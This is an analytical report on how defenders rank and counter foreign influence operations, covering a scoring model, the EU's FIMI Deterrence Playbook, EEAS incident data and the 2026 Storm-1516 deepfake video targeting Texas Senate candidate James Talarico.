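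The score depends as much on the defence as on the operator. A platform that can only delete posts may give the state-backed team a low priority, while a finance ministry that can freeze the team's payments gives it a high one.

### What happens when a rating is wrong

The next table changes the rating of one operator at a time.

| Ratings used | Dentist | Agency | State-backed team | Highest priority |
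|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.56 | Agency |
| Agency is less skilled than it looked | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.56 | Dentist |
| State-backed team has less money than it seemed | 0.72 | 0.90 | 1.40 | State-backed team |
| Dentist has better distribution than anyone knew | 8.64 | 0.90 | 0.56 | Dentist |

In the second row, the raters had given the agency credit for fluent articles that a model wrote. Its real chance of finding an audience is 10%. It is also worse at rebuilding, so the defence would prevent 60% of the harm. With these figures, the agency drops from first place to last.

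In the third row, the raters had scored the state-backed team as if it had its sponsor's resources. The team is actually funded by a small contract, so blocking one payment service would prevent half the harm instead of a fifth.

In the last row, the dentist turns out to run the town's largest Facebook group, which raises his chance of reaching an audience from 5% to 60% and his score twelvefold. An error about distribution can matter this much because the original estimate was so low. A 5% chance can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, while a defence that prevents 80% of the harm can rise only to 100%. A team with an hour to check one thing should usually find out who will distribute the material.

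Ranges are safer than single numbers. If the agency's chance of reaching its audience is between 10% and 40%, its score is between 0.3 and 1.2, a range that includes the other two operators' original scores. The evidence then does not support ranking the three in any order, and the team could start with the cheapest defence while it looks for better information.

### The EU's Deterrence Playbook

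Governments can also try to make operations more expensive to run. The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, calls such operations foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). Its "FIMI Deterrence Playbook", published in March 2026, follows an operation from funding to posts and matches each stage with measures that EU institutions and member states already have (EEAS, 2026).

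1. While the sponsor finds money, staff and contractors, governments can sanction the people and companies involved, and police can investigate crimes such as illegal financing or money laundering. The aim is to make it riskier to work as a contractor or front company.
2. When the operator acquires accounts, web addresses and servers, sanctions can cut off hosting and other services, police can seize equipment, and platforms can close fake accounts. The operator has to spend time and money on replacements.
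3. Once the operator starts publishing, platforms can limit artificial amplification and advertising income, and police can seek the removal of illegal material such as threats or forged documents. Sanctions affect this stage only indirectly, through the people and services behind the posts.

Resilience measures, including media education and public exposure of influence operations, apply at every rating level. They may reduce what the sponsor gets for its money, though they don't stop an operator from publishing.

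The playbook requires different findings about resources for each measure. The last two columns are inferences from the conditions that EEAS lists.

| Measure | How it raises costs | Finding about resources it needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Freeze assets, restrict travel and ban others from providing money or services | Named people or companies, who owns or controls them, and who supplies them | The exact headcount or budget |
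| Law enforcement | Arrests, fines and seizure of servers or funds | Payments, contracts or registrations that help to prove a particular crime | A sponsor, if the supplier broke the law |
| Digital regulation | Removes accounts, advertising income and artificial reach | Which accounts one operator controls, and whether it hides who pays | The names of the staff |
| Resilience | Makes the material less persuasive | How long the operator can continue, so that the response lasts as long | A named operator |

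Sanctions need the most agreement because every EU member state has to approve a listing, so one government can block it even when the evidence is good. The EEAS counts about 150 people and organisations listed for FIMI under the EU's Ukraine sanctions, 12 under its Belarus sanctions and more than 50 under its sanctions on Russia's destabilising activities. Those listed include the Social Design Agency and John Mark Dougan.

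The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, places duties on platforms, but not on an operator or sponsor unless they run a regulated service themselves. In September 2025 TikTok removed more than 13,000 fake accounts that attacked Moldova's government during an election, but the people who ran them could open new ones.

Police can sometimes remove a supplier instead. In Operation SIMCARTEL in 2025, European police arrested seven people and dismantled a network behind 49 million fake accounts. The network hid its customers' identities and served various illegal activities, so the accounts cannot all be assumed to have spread propaganda.

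EEAS reports that activity in the Social Design Agency's Doppelgänger campaign stayed fairly stable or fell slightly in 2025, although the agency was under EU sanctions. The operators registered fewer imitation web addresses and seem to have dropped their usual methods on Meta's platforms. Another of the agency's projects, the news site RRN, changed its name and carried on. These changes are signs of pressure, but EEAS doesn't estimate how much the measures hindered the agency or what it would have done without them. The evidence supports a more modest claim than EEAS's comparison of an operation to a house of cards that collapses if defenders remove the right parts.

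### Setting priorities without a named operator

EEAS detected 540 incidents in 2025, across about 10,500 social media channels and websites. Of these, 147 (27%) involved AI, up from 41 in 2024. EEAS attributed 29% of the incidents to Russia and 6% to China. It did not attribute the other 65%, about 350 incidents, though they show signs of coordination with known Russian or Chinese channels.

These figures do not describe influence operations in general, because EEAS does not cover every region or language and describes its sample as selective. Of the posts and other items it found, 88% were on X, partly because X gives researchers easier access to data than most large platforms do. The rise in AI use may also partly reflect better detection.

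Defenders can still set priorities for unattributed operations, because much of a rating describes behaviour. EEAS groups incidents into "information manipulation sets", each of which collects the methods, tools and resources that seem to come from one actor, even if that actor is unknown. A rater can judge the skill visible in a set and estimate its distribution without naming a sponsor. The set's history also helps the rater estimate the chance of another attempt. For example, EEAS noticed that activity from two Russia-aligned sets shifted to Armenia after Moldova's election, and expected to see the same methods again before Armenia's election in June 2026.

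The table compares four sets in 2025.

| Set | Activity | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| Portal Kombat, also called Pravda | About 10,000 articles a day on 101 websites | No meaningful genuine response |
| Operation Overload, also called Matryoshka | More than 700 videos, up to 20 a day | No meaningful genuine response |
| RRN and related media brands | About 15 articles a week | Very rare and slight genuine engagement |
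| Storm-1516, also called CopyCop | Five networks with 453 websites, and nearly twice the previous year's output | 5,000 to 4 million views, and some genuine debate |

A defender who ranked the sets by volume would start with Portal Kombat, but one who wanted to protect people from false stories would start with Storm-1516, the only set that the EEAS says has entered real public debate. Portal Kombat could still deserve attention if its articles influence chatbots, so the priority depends partly on which audience the defender is protecting.

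The EEAS describes Storm-1516 as unattributed but aligned with Russia, even though the EU has sanctioned Dougan. These positions are compatible because evidence against one participant does not establish who directs Storm-1516 as a whole.

Not knowing who is behind an operation mainly affects which defences are available. Platforms can still close linked accounts, police can investigate a criminal supplier, and officials can warn the public about a method, but a government can't freeze the assets of an unknown sponsor. An unavailable defence has a *d* of zero in the calculation, however dangerous the operator is.

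Grouping incidents into sets can also make separate operators look like one. EEAS found a network of fake accounts on X that promoted both the Russia-aligned Overload and China's Spamouflage. It thinks the network probably works for whoever pays, so the shared accounts are no reason to merge the two sets.

A supplier like this may deserve a higher priority than any of its customers. Suppose that closing an account seller would take six weeks and prevent three points of harm from each of five operators. The score would be 15 divided by six, or 2.5, well above the original scores of the dentist, the agency and the state-backed team. The defenders would need to establish that the seller supplied the five operators and that the operators couldn't easily replace it, but they wouldn't need to name them.

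### Exposing an operation or staying silent

Publicity can warn people about an operation and discourage advertisers or contractors from working with it. It can also spread the story, and an operator may use the coverage to impress its sponsor, as the Social Design Agency did.

Three of the people Mirza and colleagues interviewed did not respond to an incident at first but kept watching it, because a response might spread a story that would otherwise die out. One fact-checker used a "tipping point" to decide when partners should act, based on whether the story had moved to another platform, how many shares it had compared with comments, whether an influencer had joined in and how long the story had been circulating. The interview does not include numbers for these signs, so two teams could apply them differently.

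Canada has published a threshold for warnings during national elections. Under a 2019 cabinet directive, a panel of five senior civil servants can make an announcement if they agree that one incident, or several together, threatens the country's ability to hold a free and fair election. They consider the possible damage to the vote and to its credibility, and their confidence in the intelligence. The threshold is high, and the panel made no announcement in the 2019 or 2021 elections.

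A high threshold protects officials from appearing to take sides over every false story, but voters may hear nothing about an operation that damages one candidate or one community. During Canada's 2025 election, officials described smaller cases at regular briefings, including posts about Mark Carney on WeChat, without the panel declaring a threat to the election as a whole.

US agencies acted on individual stories in 2024. The FBI, ODNI and the cybersecurity agency CISA blamed Russia for a fake video of somebody destroying ballots in Pennsylvania. They did so the day after it appeared, when local officials had already shown it was false. To make such a statement quickly, agencies need good evidence about the one video, but they don't need to find that the election itself is in danger.

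Neither approach requires an operator to be skilled. The ratings are more useful for deciding how to respond. If the dentist's posts have twelve readers, the platform can remove them quietly. If the agency has begun announcing the wrong polling date, election officials should publish the right one at once, even if they don't know who the agency's client is. If the state-backed team is likely to try again, a description of its methods may help people recognise the next video.

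Naming the sponsor is a separate decision, because officials can be highly confident that a video is fake while still unsure who paid for it.

### The fake video of James Talarico

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of sexual assault. The video showed a supposed former student speaking to the camera. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, judged that AI had probably generated it, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people to malign Senate* (2026). Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, partly because accounts sharing the new material had shared the group's earlier videos.

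The account had little history. *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026) reports that somebody had opened it in September with a real man's name and photograph. Fifteen bots shared the video at once, and then a right-wing account with 185,000 followers shared it too. Shalev's newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration, but its description fits Storm-1516's usual methods.

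The video had more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026). Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026) reports more than 1.3 million views for one post. The operators therefore reached a large audience without a large following of their own, though another account's following helped. Even that account's 185,000 followers can't easily explain the total, because 850,000 views is more than four per follower.

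Some of the Talarico video's views may have been fake. Meduza cites a Bloomberg investigation of Matryoshka, a different network, whose videos could gain up to 200,000 views in an hour and then no more, with almost no likes or reposts. Published accounts of the Talarico video do not report this pattern. Some copies still online a week later had hundreds of shares, which suggests that at least some of the interest was real.

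Chatbots gave the claim another route to voters. The next morning, NewsGuard found that Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating it. AI Overview, which puts an AI-written answer above search results, cited pages that did not mention the accusation. Jessica Brandt, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes this to a "data void", meaning that the false story was online before reliable outlets had published anything about it. She adds that Storm-1516 may have benefited from the chatbots without planning to.

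Chatbots did better in an earlier test. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled in June. All of them, and AI Overview, corrected the false premise. NPR published its test at the end of August, so the chatbots probably had weeks of reporting to draw on, while the Talarico video was less than a day old. The two results suggest that chatbots are most likely to repeat a false story in its first hours, though two cases can't establish how often this happens.

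Nobody has published how many people asked a chatbot about Talarico, so a rater can't add these answers to the view count. But the estimate of *r* should account for them. Otherwise, a rater might give a new account with no followers the same 5% chance of reaching an audience as the dentist, even though its operators have friendly influencers and a good chance of being quoted by a search engine.

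The EEAS report could easily lead defenders into a related mistake, because it gives conflicting accounts of Storm-1516's AI videos. One chapter describes them as obvious fakes with limited engagement, while another reports as many as 4 million views and calls the set the only one with real organic engagement. A defender who had read only the former chapter would have been badly prepared for October.

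The case for silence was also weaker for the video. Within a day it had shown most of the fact-checker's tipping-point signs, so a correction was unlikely to give it much more publicity. An early correction would also have given chatbots a reliable page to find. Silence would still be better for a story with twelve views, but officials could prepare a correction and publish it if the story spread.

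### What US agencies still do

The US government cut much of its work on foreign influence before the 2026 midterms. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and CISA put staff who had worked on election disinformation on leave. In April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation. In August Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced cuts to ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Brandt had directed.

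NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026), summarising New York Times reporting, describes classified US intelligence assessments that the Kremlin had authorised another online campaign. Officials were also watching Iran and China. They had found no evidence that Russia was trying to compromise voting equipment, and they thought its campaign was less extensive and less coordinated than some earlier ones.

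The agencies also still brief Congress. In October Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, both Democrats on intelligence committees, told Politico about a classified report on Russian attempts to discredit candidates. Voters therefore heard about the findings from politicians whose party was a target. The findings may be right, but a Republican voter has more reason to doubt the politicians' account than a joint statement from the agencies.

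Such statements seem to have stopped, at least for these videos. CISA did not answer when the Associated Press asked about the fakes aimed at Talarico and at Sherrod Brown, a Democratic candidate in Ohio. By the night before the election, Shalev (2026) had found no statement from the director of national intelligence, the FBI or CISA that named Russia (*Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we’ll fund out if it worked*). The agencies may have warned candidates or platforms privately.

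X removed the first posts and suspended the accounts behind them, and outside researchers made the public attribution. Their work was good enough to justify removing the video and warning voters. Sanctioning a sponsor or prosecuting a contractor would probably require intercepts and bank records that only government agencies can obtain.
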